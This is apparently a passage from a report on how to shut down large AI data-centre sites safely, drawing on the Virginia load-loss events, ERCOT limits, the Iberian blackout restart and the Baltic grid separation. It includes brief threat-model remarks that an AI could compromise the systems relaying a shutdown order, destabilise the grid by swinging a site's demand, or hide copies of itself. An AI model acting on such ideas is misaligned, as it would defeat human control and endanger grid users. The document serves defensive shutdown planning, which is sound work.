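The new rules require recovery drills, and the committee wants organisations with standbys to hold a realistic one at least once a year. The committee's model is Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs nuclear power stations, which cuts the power to its own head office without warning and aims to recover within four hours. An official there told the committee that such drills interrupt services, so they need the backing of whoever runs the organisation. Nobody appears to have published results from a similar test of the Daejeon systems, most of which do not yet have a standby.

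The ministry plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. It is moving 50 systems to commercial clouds in 2026 and more from 2027, and the committee has proposed the postal system as one of the first major candidates. The move should reduce the danger of relying on one ageing building. But commercial clouds also host AI, so an order to shut down another organisation's AI could stop South Korea's post. That could not have happened while the postal system ran in a building that only the government used. The ministry could limit the risk by keeping the postal system's standby with a different company or in Gongju.

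## Sudden disconnection of data centres from the Virginia grid

Staff in Daejeon took three and a half hours to switch off one building, which gave the electricity grid plenty of time to adjust. In northern Virginia, groups of data centres have several times stopped drawing grid power within seconds. The largest of these events, in July 2026, removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand. Nobody ordered these disconnections, but they are the best guide to how abruptly stopping a large AI site would affect the grid. The data centres had switched to their own backup power, so cutting the grid supply to an AI site might not stop the AI.

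### Six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7:00 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, then tried to reconnect it, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning strikes, last only an instant. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* reports six short circuits in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. Each cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

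Over the same period, local demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. News reports said about 60 data centres were involved. Their own equipment had moved them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them.

A data centre's batteries take over the moment the grid voltage falls. When the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds, an ordinary battery system returns the computers to the grid. Some sites use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over. Staff usually have to reconnect those sites by hand.

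Many data centres also switch to backup power if three disturbances occur within a minute, and stay on it until someone switches them back. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". On 10 July, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

The rule makes sense for a single data centre, because three dips in a minute suggest that the supply is about to fail. It caused trouble because many neighbouring data centres had the same rule and experienced the same dips.

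### Frequency and voltage

The grid frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rose, peaking at 7% above normal. Voltage drops as current flows along a line, so operators in areas of heavy demand use capacitor banks to raise it. When the demand disappears, the line loses less voltage but the capacitors keep raising it. Operators in Virginia brought the voltage down by switching off some of the capacitor banks.

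Frequency is nearly the same across a whole connected grid, so generators hundreds of kilometres away can help correct it. Voltage is mostly local, so equipment near the lost load has to correct it. Neither reached a dangerous level that evening, according to NERC, but utilities had long planned for suddenly losing a large power station, not this much demand.

### The larger event of July 2026

Similar disconnections followed, including two in 2025 for which the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025) gives figures from Dominion Energy, the local utility. The fourth row of the table comes from Dominion and PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia.

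| Date | Cause | Load that left the grid | Highest frequency | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | Failed lightning arrester | About 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | Mostly after hours |
| 17 February 2025 | Tree hitting a line | 1,800 MW | Unknown | Unknown |
| 19 June 2025 | Another fault on the line hit in February | About 1,300 MW | Unknown | Within 20 to 90 seconds |
| 22 July 2026 | Broken connection on a line | About 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | Within 30 minutes |

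PJM puts the February 2025 loss at only about 1,500 megawatts. In June 2025, twenty sites switched to backup power, but they all switched back almost at once. Dominion had by then persuaded data centres to change the settings that determine when they disconnect from the grid. The changes evidently helped, but they did not prevent a loss three times as large 13 months later.

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. The line's automatic reconnection again caused repeated faults. The first loss of load was 2,970 megawatts, according to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Voltage rose, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts disconnected. The two waves add up to more than the overall fall of 3,800 megawatts, perhaps because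 some of the first had already returned. Their timing is a little uncertain, because PJM's readings show almost the whole fall before the time Dominion gives for the second wave.

According to PJM, the high voltage left by the first group of data centres caused the second group to disconnect. This was a short cascading failure. Each site that disconnects raises the voltage for the rest, and the process stops only when the remaining sites can tolerate the voltage or someone lowers it. Within four minutes of the fault, automatic equipment and operators had switched off capacitor banks and connected two reactors, which lower voltage.

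Surplus electricity also spread to neighbouring grids, increasing the flow to them by about 3,200 megawatts in 30 seconds. PJM told power stations to generate less and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that Wharton says the rules allow.

PJM was serving nearly 100,000 megawatts at the time, which helped because many power stations were running and could reduce their output. A commentary in the trade magazine POWER points out that generators already at their minimum output cannot reduce it further. On a mild spring night, with less demand and fewer generators running, the same loss would probably have been harder to absorb.

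### How fast the frequency rises

Engineers can estimate the initial rise in frequency from the energy stored in the power stations' spinning machines. This energy gives the grid inertia, which is resistance to a change of speed. The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds the machines could supply their full rated power from stored energy alone. The stored energy is therefore H × S, where S is the combined rating of the generators spinning in step with the grid.

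When load disappears, the surplus power goes into the machines and speeds them up. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a small percentage rise in energy causes a rise half as large in speed, and therefore in frequency. This gives:

rate of rise = (lost load × nominal frequency) / (2 × H × S)

Suppose a 60-hertz grid with 100 gigawatts of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses 2 gigawatts of load. The generators store 400 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and the surplus adds 2 more every second, an increase of 0.5%. Because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, the frequency rises by about 0.25% a second, or 0.15 hertz per second.

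That is the rate before generators respond. Their automatic controls start to reduce output within seconds, which is why frequency rose by less than a tenth of a hertz in the real Virginia events. Virginia is also part of a grid that covers most of eastern North America and has far more generation than the example's 100 gigawatts.

If the operator of the same 2-gigawatt site instead reduced its demand by 100 megawatts a minute over 20 minutes, the surplus after ten seconds would be only 17 megawatts. If no generator responded, the frequency would take a minute to rise by 0.225 hertz, compared with a second and a half after the sudden loss. In practice, generators would respond well before then. A grid of that size can follow 100 megawatts a minute without difficulty, and operators would have time to switch off capacitor banks one at a time as the voltage rose.

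The formula doesn't account for voltage, which depends on where the load was. A grid with ample inertia could still have voltage problems around one large campus.

### The largest loss that Texas can bear

Texas has less room for error because its grid operator, ERCOT, runs a separate grid. That grid's record demand is about 85,500 megawatts (ERCOT, 2025), less than PJM alone was serving on the morning of the July 2026 event.

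ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) puts the limit for an area at 3,200 megawatts of computing load prone to disconnecting when the voltage dips. Above that, a single fault could disconnect enough load to start cascading outages of power stations and other customers. The limit depends on the study and may change again. Grid Monitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025) mentions possible losses above 2,600 megawatts in ERCOT's earlier work.

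The formula suggests why the Texas limit is where it is. On a quiet night with 40 gigawatts of spinning generators and the same inertia constant of 4 seconds, a loss of 3.2 gigawatts of demand would start the frequency rising at 0.6 hertz per second. These figures are illustrative, not ERCOT's. The Virginia loss of July 2026 would have exceeded the Texas limit by about 600 megawatts.

No single AI site is yet that large, not even Colossus 2, so even the Texas grid should be able to withstand the abrupt stop of one campus. But the stop could also disconnect nearby data centres. If officials cut off 1,200 megawatts in a district where another 2,500 megawatts of data centres could not tolerate the resulting rise in voltage, the total loss of demand could reach 3,700 megawatts. Dominion reports that data centres in Loudoun County alone can draw about 4,250 megawatts. Before an abrupt stop, the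 grid operator would need to know how much power the target uses and how sensitive the surrounding data centres are to voltage changes.

The margin is likely to shrink. By April 2026, developers had asked ERCOT to study connections for more than 410,000 megawatts of large new loads by 2030, about 92% of it for computing. They will build only some of that, but even a small part would be many times the limit. ERCOT's studies found that new transmission lines and equipment could not completely remove the risk.

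### New requirements for large loads

Regulators have responded with ride-through requirements, which oblige a data centre to stay connected during a brief disturbance or return quickly. They also want better information about what large customers' equipment will do.

NERC found that most grid companies did not have adequate procedures for computing loads, so in May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), with seven actions for them to take. Several of these would also help anyone planning an AI shutdown. Planners should find out what generators a site has, when it switches to them, how fast its demand can rise or fall, and what it is used for, such as training or serving AI models. Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centres and give them instructions in an emergency. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot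 fine them for ignoring the actions.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November. NERC's first standards cover how data centres connect to the grid and what data they must supply for computer models. PJM expects NERC's ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

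The draft standards apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or above, up from 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts in the May draft (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The change may matter little for grid stability, but it leaves more sites outside the rules. A dangerous AI could well be running at one of those sites, and NERC would have no data about it.

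PJM (2026) proposes its own ride-through rules for loads of 50 megawatts or more, starting on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such loads and expects up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030.

ERCOT's rule took effect on 1 August 2026 and requires a site to restore at least 90% of its load within half a second of the voltage recovering from a brief disturbance (ERCOT, *PUCT Report*, 2026). Industrial customers and a cryptocurrency group had argued that state law did not let ERCOT regulate electricity customers. ERCOT replied that its general duty to keep the grid reliable gave it enough authority, and proposed to exempt data centres that were already running or had firm agreements to connect. Under that exemption, the existing sites that officials might have to stop today could still disconnect suddenly, as Virginia's did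 in 2024.

Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, reports that a NERC working group recommends the Texas rule as the starting point for the rest of the continent. It also covers how large loads return to normal operation. A quick return is best after a fault of a few milliseconds, because the generators are still running at full output. After a long shutdown, power stations have reduced their output or switched off, so the restart needs a ramp too. If 2 gigawatts of computers came back at once, the frequency would fall as fast as it had risen.

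### Why cutting the grid supply may not stop the AI

A utility's meter drops to nearly zero whether a data centre switches to backup power or shuts down. When demand fell by about 1,260 megawatts in July 2024, many of the affected computers were presumably still running on diesel power for hours afterwards.

Colgan and colleagues argue that officials cannot count on a fast electrical shutdown, partly because backup power kept data centres running in the two recent events. The Virginia data centres disconnected themselves, so this was not a test of a utility deliberately cutting the supply. But backup power is designed for a loss of grid supply, so the generators would probably start if a utility opened its switches.

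Cutting the grid supply alone would shut down the AI chips only where backup power fails, as it did at Google's London data centre, or where the chips have no backup, as at Microsoft's campus near Atlanta.

A real power stop would have to deal with every source of electricity.

| Source | Why it could keep the AI running | What the stop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | A site may have more than one, and protective equipment may reconnect them automatically | Open every switch and lock it open |
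| Diesel or gas generators | They start by themselves and run as long as they have fuel | Disable the automatic start, stop the engines and close the fuel valves |
| Large central batteries | They carry the computers until the generators start | Open the switches on their output, or let them run down |
| Small batteries in the server racks | There may be tens of thousands of them | Let them run down |
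| Flywheel systems | The flywheel turns a generator until the engine starts | Disable the engine, then let the flywheel slow down |
| A power station on the site | It can supply the computers without the grid | Shut it down or disconnect it from the data halls |

Disabling the small batteries one by one would be impractical. NERC describes units in the racks that each supply 3 to 4 kilowatts, so a site with 100 megawatts of computing could have 25,000 to 33,000 of them. They only need to last until a generator starts, so they should be empty within minutes if staff disable the generators before cutting the grid supply. If staff cut the grid supply first, they would have to stop generators that were already running.

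Someone also has to check the generators and the machines on site to confirm the result. Repair crews need to be careful too, because a line that the utility has switched off may still be live from the customer's end. During the July 2026 event, one data centre fed electricity back into the faulty line on each of three attempts to reconnect it.

Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI could compromise the computers that relay a shutdown order, so the people carrying out a shutdown may not be able to trust the site's control software. Generators with a manual stop and switches that can be opened by hand would make this less of a problem. The FBI also warned the Virginia working group that a hostile state could use a compromised data centre to destabilise the grid. An AI that controlled a site's power equipment could presumably do the same by making the site's demand jump up and down.

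### Stopping quickly without a sudden loss of load

Ramping down a 2-gigawatt site over twenty minutes would leave a dangerous AI running for a long time, but cutting the site's load instantly could cause neighbouring data centres to disconnect from the grid.

A cooperative operator could move the site to its own generators one block at a time, at about 100 megawatts a minute, and then stop the generators. The site would no longer be drawing power from the grid, so stopping them would not affect the grid's frequency or voltage. The AI would keep its computers during the 20-minute transfer, but staff could cut its network links at the start.

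However, cutting the links to a site that serves models could remove a large part of its electricity demand within seconds, because chips use much less power when they have no work. Stopping the model's software everywhere at once would have the same effect. To make the drop more gradual, the operator could disconnect or stop servers in blocks, or give idle chips meaningless calculations while the power ramps down.

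If the operator refuses or cannot act, an abrupt cut may be the only option left. Even a few minutes' private warning, with no reason given, would help the grid operator, which could reduce generation in advance, switch off capacitor banks and keep other power stations ready to cut their output.

Grid operators already have a procedure for asking data centres to switch to their own generators. On 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, PJM warned large customers in parts of its area that it might ask them to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, the body that oversees grid reliability in the region. It did not end up asking. The procedure relieves the grid but leaves the computers running, so it could serve as the first step of an AI shutdown, which would still need to turn the computers off.

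### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas already requires some data centres to be disconnectable. Under Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, utilities must be able to cut power to customers that use 75 megawatts or more and connect after 31 December 2025. This applies during "firm load shed", the forced blackouts that a grid operator orders when supply cannot meet demand. The utility or the customer must install any equipment needed before the connection goes live. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities.

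The law is meant to ration electricity during a shortage. In a severe winter storm, ERCOT could have a utility cut off a large data centre to keep electricity flowing to more homes. The law doesn't address what the computers are doing. Whether any official could lawfully use the same switch against a dangerous AI depends on government powers, and the engineering case for doing so is weak anyway.

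The switch cuts only the grid supply. The law requires customers to disclose backup generation that could meet at least half of their demand, and in an emergency ERCOT may, after notice, tell them to use less power or run those generators. A data centre that obeyed by starting its generators would fully meet the law's purpose while its AI kept running.

During a shortage, the grid's frequency is low or about to fall, so losing a gigawatt of demand helps. In an AI emergency on an ordinary day, supply and demand would be in balance, and the same disconnection would create a one-gigawatt surplus. A utility that had practised only for shortages would need a different plan, with generators ready to reduce their output.

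Still, the law gives Texas a tested way to disconnect a large site and a record of its backup generators, both of which an AI shutdown would need. Other governments could require both without deciding who may order a shutdown. They would want to include existing sites, which Texas's disconnection switch requirement doesn't cover, and add a way to stop the generators.

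## Grid separation and restart in Iberia and the Baltic states

Virginia's grid absorbed the sudden loss of about 3,800 megawatts of demand in July 2026, but the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 after losing about 2,500 megawatts of generation in little more than a minute. The collapse left over 50 million people without electricity, and operators had to restart the grid almost from nothing. Official investigators have described the restart nearly minute by minute. Eleven weeks before the collapse, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had deliberately disconnected their grid from Russia's and joined it to continental Europe's without a widespread outage.

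### Why the Iberian grid collapsed

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that many interacting factors caused the blackout. The main problem was high voltage. Power stations can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power on an alternating-current line that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when their output fell.

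Half an hour before the collapse, power flows across the grid began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this lightened the load on each line and raised the voltage. From 12:32 pm the voltage climbed quickly. Protective equipment disconnected 355 megawatts of generation near Granada, and larger losses followed in other provinces within twenty seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports losses of more than 2,500 megawatts in about 78 seconds. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and its alternating-current lines to France had opened. Digital Substation reports that 25,638 megawatts of demand lost supply in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

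Virginia's data centres had a similar effect on one another in July 2026, when each site that disconnected raised the voltage for its neighbours. In Spain, automatic defences cut off customers as the frequency fell, which is the standard remedy for a shortage of generation. A government committee, whose report La Moncloa (the prime minister's office) published, found that this may have pushed the voltage even higher by taking load off the lines. Abruptly disconnecting a large data centre in south-west Spain would have had the same effect. A disconnection that a grid could absorb on most days may therefore be dangerous at certain moments, so officials would need to check with the grid operator first.

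The controllers also ran out of time. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's reactors was connected at 12:32 pm, and staff could not connect the rest by hand quickly enough. After the oscillations, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had called up a gas-fired power station in Andalusia, but it needed an hour and a half to start, according to the company's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025). A few minutes' private warning of an AI shutdown would give a grid operator time to switch equipment in or out, but not to start a power station.

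### How a black start works

A black start means restarting a dead grid from power stations that need no outside supply. Most stations need outside power to start. A gas-fired station, for example, has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate anything, and it normally takes that power from the grid. A hydroelectric station needs so little power that a battery or a small diesel engine can open the water gates and magnetise the generator. Falling water then drives the turbine.

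Once the station is running, engineers use it to energise a line to the next place that needs power. They work one section at a time, because a long line with no load raises the voltage at its far end and can trip the station feeding it. The first lines mostly lead to other power stations. Nuclear stations need power urgently because their fuel needs cooling even after the reactors stop. By 2:46 pm, all of Spain's nuclear stations had confirmed an outside supply for their own equipment. Almost two hours later, the grid was meeting only 8% of the country's demand.

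The station and the lines around it now form an island, a part of the grid running separately from the rest. Operators add customers to it in blocks. Each block slows the generators until they increase their output, and in a small island they slow sharply. By the same calculation as for Virginia, adding 20 megawatts to an island with 400 megawatts of generators would make the frequency start to fall at about 0.3 hertz per second, a hundred times faster than in a 40-gigawatt grid. Operators therefore start with small blocks and let the frequency settle before adding another.

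Operators also have to keep the island balanced while it grows. Usually one station controls the frequency while the others hold a steady output. Solar panels make this harder, because many switch themselves back on when the line goes live, and operators often cannot see or control them. Power Magazine reports that reconnecting areas with a lot of solar too early can make a fragile island collapse. Spain limited generation from renewables and some smaller plants until 7:03 am the next day.

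When two islands are large and stable enough, operators join them. They bring both to the same frequency and voltage, wait until their cycles line up, and close the switch between them. If they close it at the wrong moment, a surge of current can damage generators or separate the islands again. Joined islands can reconnect bigger blocks of load at once, because more generators share each sudden change in load.

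### The restart in Spain and Portugal

Spain could restart faster by drawing power from the French and Moroccan grids, which were still working, than by relying on its own hydroelectric stations. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that the first Spanish substation to regain power was Hernani, near the French border, at 12:43 pm, ten minutes after the collapse. Moroccan power arrived at 1:04 pm. Power Peak Digest reports eight islands in Spain by 3:30 pm, some of them built around hydroelectric stations. The figures in the table come from La Moncloa.

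| Time | Demand supplied (MW) | Share of forecast demand | From France (MW) | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:07 pm | 31 | 0% | 31 | First customers reconnected, at Irun |
| 4:30 pm | 1,905 | 8% | 1,375 | First thermal unit running since 3:14 pm |
| 6:30 pm | 3,943 | 16% | 1,685 | Duero and Basque islands joined at 5:49 pm |
| 8:30 pm | 9,146 | 35% | 1,685 | Catalan and Basque islands joined at 7:53 pm |
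| 10:30 pm | 12,751 | 48% | 800 | 13 thermal units running at 9:20 pm |
| Midnight | 14,074 | 61% | 312 | 21 thermal units running at 11:32 pm |
| 2:00 am | 16,118 | 78% | 20 | Stations sharing automatic frequency control |
| 5:00 am | 18,563 | 92% | 190 | All high-voltage substations live by 4:00 am |
| 7:00 am | 25,794 | 99.95% | 1,057 | Almost every customer reconnected |

Operators restored about 650 megawatts an hour in the first six hours. In the next four, with the main grid islands joined and more stations running, they restored about 2,200 an hour. A black start is slow at first because the amount of load operators can reconnect at once depends on how much generation is already running. At 4:30 pm, a 2-gigawatt AI campus at full power would have used more electricity than Spain had restored to all its customers. A large AI site that is already off should therefore stay off until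 late in the restart, and then return gradually.

French power made up almost three-quarters of Spain's supply at 4:30 pm but only 6% at 10:30 pm. Red Eléctrica says the restart shows the importance of links between countries. But Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that twice the link capacity would not have made recovery any faster, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The figures partly support him, since Spain was taking less from France by late evening while half its demand was still unsupplied. The links were probably most valuable in the first hours, when a second source would have been hard to find.

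Portugal could not draw on foreign power at first because Spain, its only neighbour, had also lost power. It began its restart with two of its own power stations (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). According to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, they were running at 4:11 pm and 5:26 pm, so even the faster one took over three and a half hours. Spain sent power across the border at 6:36 pm, and Portugal's high-voltage grid was fully restored by 12:22 am.

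### The islands that failed

According to Power Magazine, attempts to build islands failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Toledo and Andalusia and on the eastern coast, and these areas had to take power from their neighbours instead. The southern island started with power from Morocco, but the link dropped out unexpectedly. Operators had to start again when the supply returned at about 2:30 pm, an hour and a half after it had first arrived. Some lines also tripped repeatedly.

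Spanish rules require certain power stations to be able to start without outside power. According to La Moncloa's report, several of them could not do so stably and joined the grid only after power reached them from another power island. The report does not name these stations. The restart still succeeded because Spain had more starting points than it needed, including two foreign grids. If each region had depended on a single station, the six affected areas might have waited much longer for power.

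The legal duty evidently did not ensure that the stations would work. ENTSO-E's panel recommends realistic tests of black start and island running at least every three years, along with joint exercises for grid operators, local distributors and power stations. These recommendations are voluntary. La Moncloa proposes penalties for stations that fail to provide the service, but a penalty imposed after a blackout comes too late to help with it, while tests can find faults beforehand.

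### Why load comes back larger than it left

Reconnected customers may draw more power than they did before the outage, an effect called cold load pickup. Appliances such as fridges, air conditioners and water heaters switch on and off through the day, so normally only some are on at any moment. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 2-kilowatt water heater that runs for a tenth of the day. On average 100 heaters are on, drawing 200 kilowatts. After a long outage nearly all the tanks are cold, so up to 1,000 heaters start together, drawing up to 2,000 kilowatts. The total falls over the next few hours as the tanks reach their set temperature.

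Motors briefly draw extra power when they start. The grid may also have to supply the part of a street's demand that rooftop solar met before the blackout, because the panels may still be off or it may be dark. Spain's grid collapsed while the sun was shining, and about half of the demand returned after 10:30 pm. The size of the extra load is unclear because the published figures include only the demand that operators met.

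The operators therefore connected fewer customers at a time than the normal load would suggest. A data centre needs the same allowance because, when its supply returns, its batteries recharge and its cooling works harder to remove the heat that has built up. Its software can also face a surge of delayed demand, as the water heaters did, and this happened with the queue for machine leases in AWS's October 2025 outage.

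### Grid crews without telephones

Many of the batteries at mobile phone masts last only a few hours, and service got worse through the afternoon as they ran down, when the grid companies most needed to talk to their crews. Power Magazine reports that the national grid operators' voice systems kept working, while those of local distributors and power stations failed. La Moncloa describes trouble with calls between control centres and field crews, and in some cases between Red Eléctrica and the distributors.

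Several distributors found that some substations they normally operated remotely did not respond to commands, even after power had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers. They had to send people by road, often between widely scattered sites. Better communications would probably have shortened the blackout, and a shorter blackout would have kept more of the mobile network running.

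ENTSO-E's panel recommends that grid operators and important power stations have voice and data links that do not use public networks and last at least 24 hours. In Spain, such links would have covered the restart up to 7:00 am, about eighteen and a half hours after the collapse, but not the whole period until the emergency formally ended at 2:36 pm. La Moncloa suggests requiring critical operators to keep backup equipment such as satellite phones.

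Railways were more visibly affected. Smartgridsinfo (2025) calls rail traffic the main difficulty during the blackout. Electric trains have almost no buffer against a loss of power, so they stopped wherever they were, stranding some passengers between stations. Once power returns, trains and crews still have to get back into position, as they probably did at DSB.

Hospitals kept emergency care going on their own generators, but many postponed planned treatment. A hospital with 24 hours of generator fuel could have outlasted the blackout almost anywhere in Spain, but one with eight hours would have needed a delivery in many places, while phones, traffic lights and petrol pumps were failing. Water usually keeps flowing for a while from raised tanks, though people in tall buildings with electric pumps can lose it at once. The official investigations concentrated on the grid, and it is unclear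 how close any hospital or waterworks came to running out.

Some of the fallbacks were dangerous. Several people in Spain died in incidents linked to the blackout, including a family thought to have inhaled fumes from a generator at home.

### The Baltic states change grids

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had shared a grid with Russia and Belarus since Soviet times, with the frequency controlled from Moscow. In 2018 they agreed a plan with Poland and the European Commission to join the continental grid instead. Over the next seven years they strengthened their lines and built nine synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that provide inertia and help control voltage but generate no electricity. The programme cost about €1.6 billion, and the EU paid most of it. Lithuania rehearsed in April 2023 by running its grid in isolation for several hours.

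On Saturday 8 February 2025, the operators disconnected the lines to Russia and Belarus one by one. The three countries then ran as a single island for about a day while the operators tested their control of frequency and voltage. On Sunday afternoon they connected to the continental grid through Poland, completing a switch that most customers would not have noticed.

The Baltic separation went smoothly mainly because almost no power was flowing across the boundary when the operators cut it. The Baltic states had stopped buying Russian electricity in 2022, so opening the lines removed neither supply nor demand. They lost the Russian grid's help in keeping the frequency steady, but the new condensers and standby power stations replaced it. Direct-current cables from Finland and Sweden also kept delivering power, because such cables can join two grids whose frequencies do not match. The operators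 went ahead even though one of the two Finnish cables had been out of service since December, which suggests that they had planned with some margin.

If the tests had gone badly, the Baltic operators could also have safely kept their grid running as an island while they dealt with the problem. The weekend went smoothly, but slower effects are still possible. La Moncloa cites the Baltic connection as one of the changes that may affect how Europe's grid oscillates.

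Spain and Portugal could not choose when to separate, so comparing the two events is not a fair test of what planning achieves. The Balearic Islands, which get part of their electricity from the Spanish mainland by direct-current cable, offer a better comparison. When the mainland grid collapsed, the cable stopped without warning and the islands lost 96.5 megawatts. Their frequency fell from 50 hertz to about 49, but local power stations restored it and no customers lost supply. The islands had a clear boundary and enough of their own generators already running. Standing preparations like these may matter more than a warning on the day.

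### What carries over to stopping and restarting computing

The Baltic operators reduced the power flow across their boundary to almost nothing before disconnecting. A cloud provider could do the same with a cluster that runs AI. It would list everything that crosses the cluster's edge, including sign-in, address records, storage and monitoring, move or copy whatever others need, and measure the remaining traffic. Partial isolation would then do little damage. This work has to come before the emergency, because systems that have been shared for years take too long to separate during one. The Baltic states took seven years, although a cluster should take far less.

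Restarting in small blocks carries over almost directly from grids to cloud regions, and so do hold points, which are steps where a shutdown or restart pauses until someone has checked a stated condition. La Moncloa distinguishes three stages at each Spanish substation. The line becomes live, the grid operator releases a certain amount of capacity, and only then does the distributor connect customers. Similarly, a cloud region could restore power to a hall, let a set number of servers start, and then reconnect customers. Before starting the next block, the operator could check that the queue for machine leases is shorter than a fixed limit. AWS's engineers had to improvise limits of this kind in October 2025.

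Spain sent its first power mainly to power stations that could then generate more, and to nuclear sites that would be dangerous without it, while most homes waited. In a cloud region, the equivalents of these stations and sites are the identity and address systems that other services need in order to start, and any service whose absence puts lives at risk. Each needs a way to start that does not depend on something still switched off. Equipment built for this purpose can fail when it is needed, as Google Cloud's London generators and Spain's hydroelectric stations show, so providers would have to test it.

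Grid communications practices should carry over to AI shutdowns with little change. The people stopping or restarting a site need phones and data links that have their own power and do not run through the cloud region they are switching off.

The largest difference is that a grid has to balance supply and demand every second, while most computing can pause. If an operator halts the training of a model, the next data hall does not fail, and the work can resume later from a saved copy. A computing restart can therefore stop at a hold point for hours, whereas someone has to keep an electrical island balanced for as long as it waits. The people who depend on the machines do not have this freedom, since a hospital cannot pause when its records system does. The computing site's electricity demand also still has to fall and rise gradually.

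Other differences make computing harder to restart. Electricity is interchangeable, so French power could supply Irun just as Spanish power could. A hospital needs its own database, so a neighbouring region can help only if it already holds a copy of the right data and software. Storage devices may also need hours of recovery after an abrupt power cut, as they did in London, whereas a power line loses nothing when it is switched off.

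Red Eléctrica also wanted to restore the whole grid, and La Moncloa found no sign of a cyberattack, so no one was known to be working against the restart. After an AI emergency, the operator would want to keep some of the computers off. A grid operator can see from the frequency within seconds whether an island is stable, but checking a cluster for hidden copies of the AI could take days and might still miss one.

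## Mathematical models of failure spreading between networks

During the Iberian blackout, mobile phone masts ran out of battery power while grid companies needed phones to coordinate the restart. The four types of interdependency describe loops like this but not how far a failure will travel around them, so researchers have built mathematical models. The best-known model draws on the blackout of 28 September 2003, when Italy's grid separated from the rest of continental Europe's and collapsed. According to *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), Italy's own power stations were supplying only 75% of the country's load when the grid separated, and the blackout lasted 18 hours.

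### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a power grid coupled to the communications network that controls it. *Nature* published the model in 2010 with the Italian blackout as its example. The nodes are power stations in one network and computers in the other, and random links join the nodes within each network. Each power station depends on one computer for control, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

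The cascade begins when some power stations fail at random, which stops their computers. The failures also cut other stations off from the main cluster, so those stop too, along with their computers. The computer network has different links, so it breaks up in different places and isolates more computers, whose power stations then stop. Failures pass back and forth between the two networks until no more nodes drop out.

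Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, P the fraction still working at the end, and k the mean degree, which is the average number of links per node. In a large random network, the chance that a node has no link to any working node is exp(−kP). For a single network this gives:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))

In the coupled pair, a node and its partner must each have a link to the working cluster in their own network, so the bracket appears twice:

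P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

A single network falls apart when p drops below 1/k, and the pair when p drops below 2.4554/k. If each node has four links on average, one network survives until 75% of its nodes have failed, but the pair survives only until about 39% have. The way they fail also differs, as the formulas show for k = 4:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
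|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the pair still has 31% of its nodes working at the threshold and collapses completely after one small further loss.

A cascade that eventually destroys both networks can look as if it is ending. When 40% of nodes fail, the share still working falls to 53% in the first round, 43% in the second and 39% in the third. By the eighth round it is near 30% and falling by only about one and a half percentage points a round. The losses then accelerate, and no working nodes remain after about fifteen rounds. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so it could be a second or a day. An operator who restarted computing because the losses were slowing could be making a mistake.

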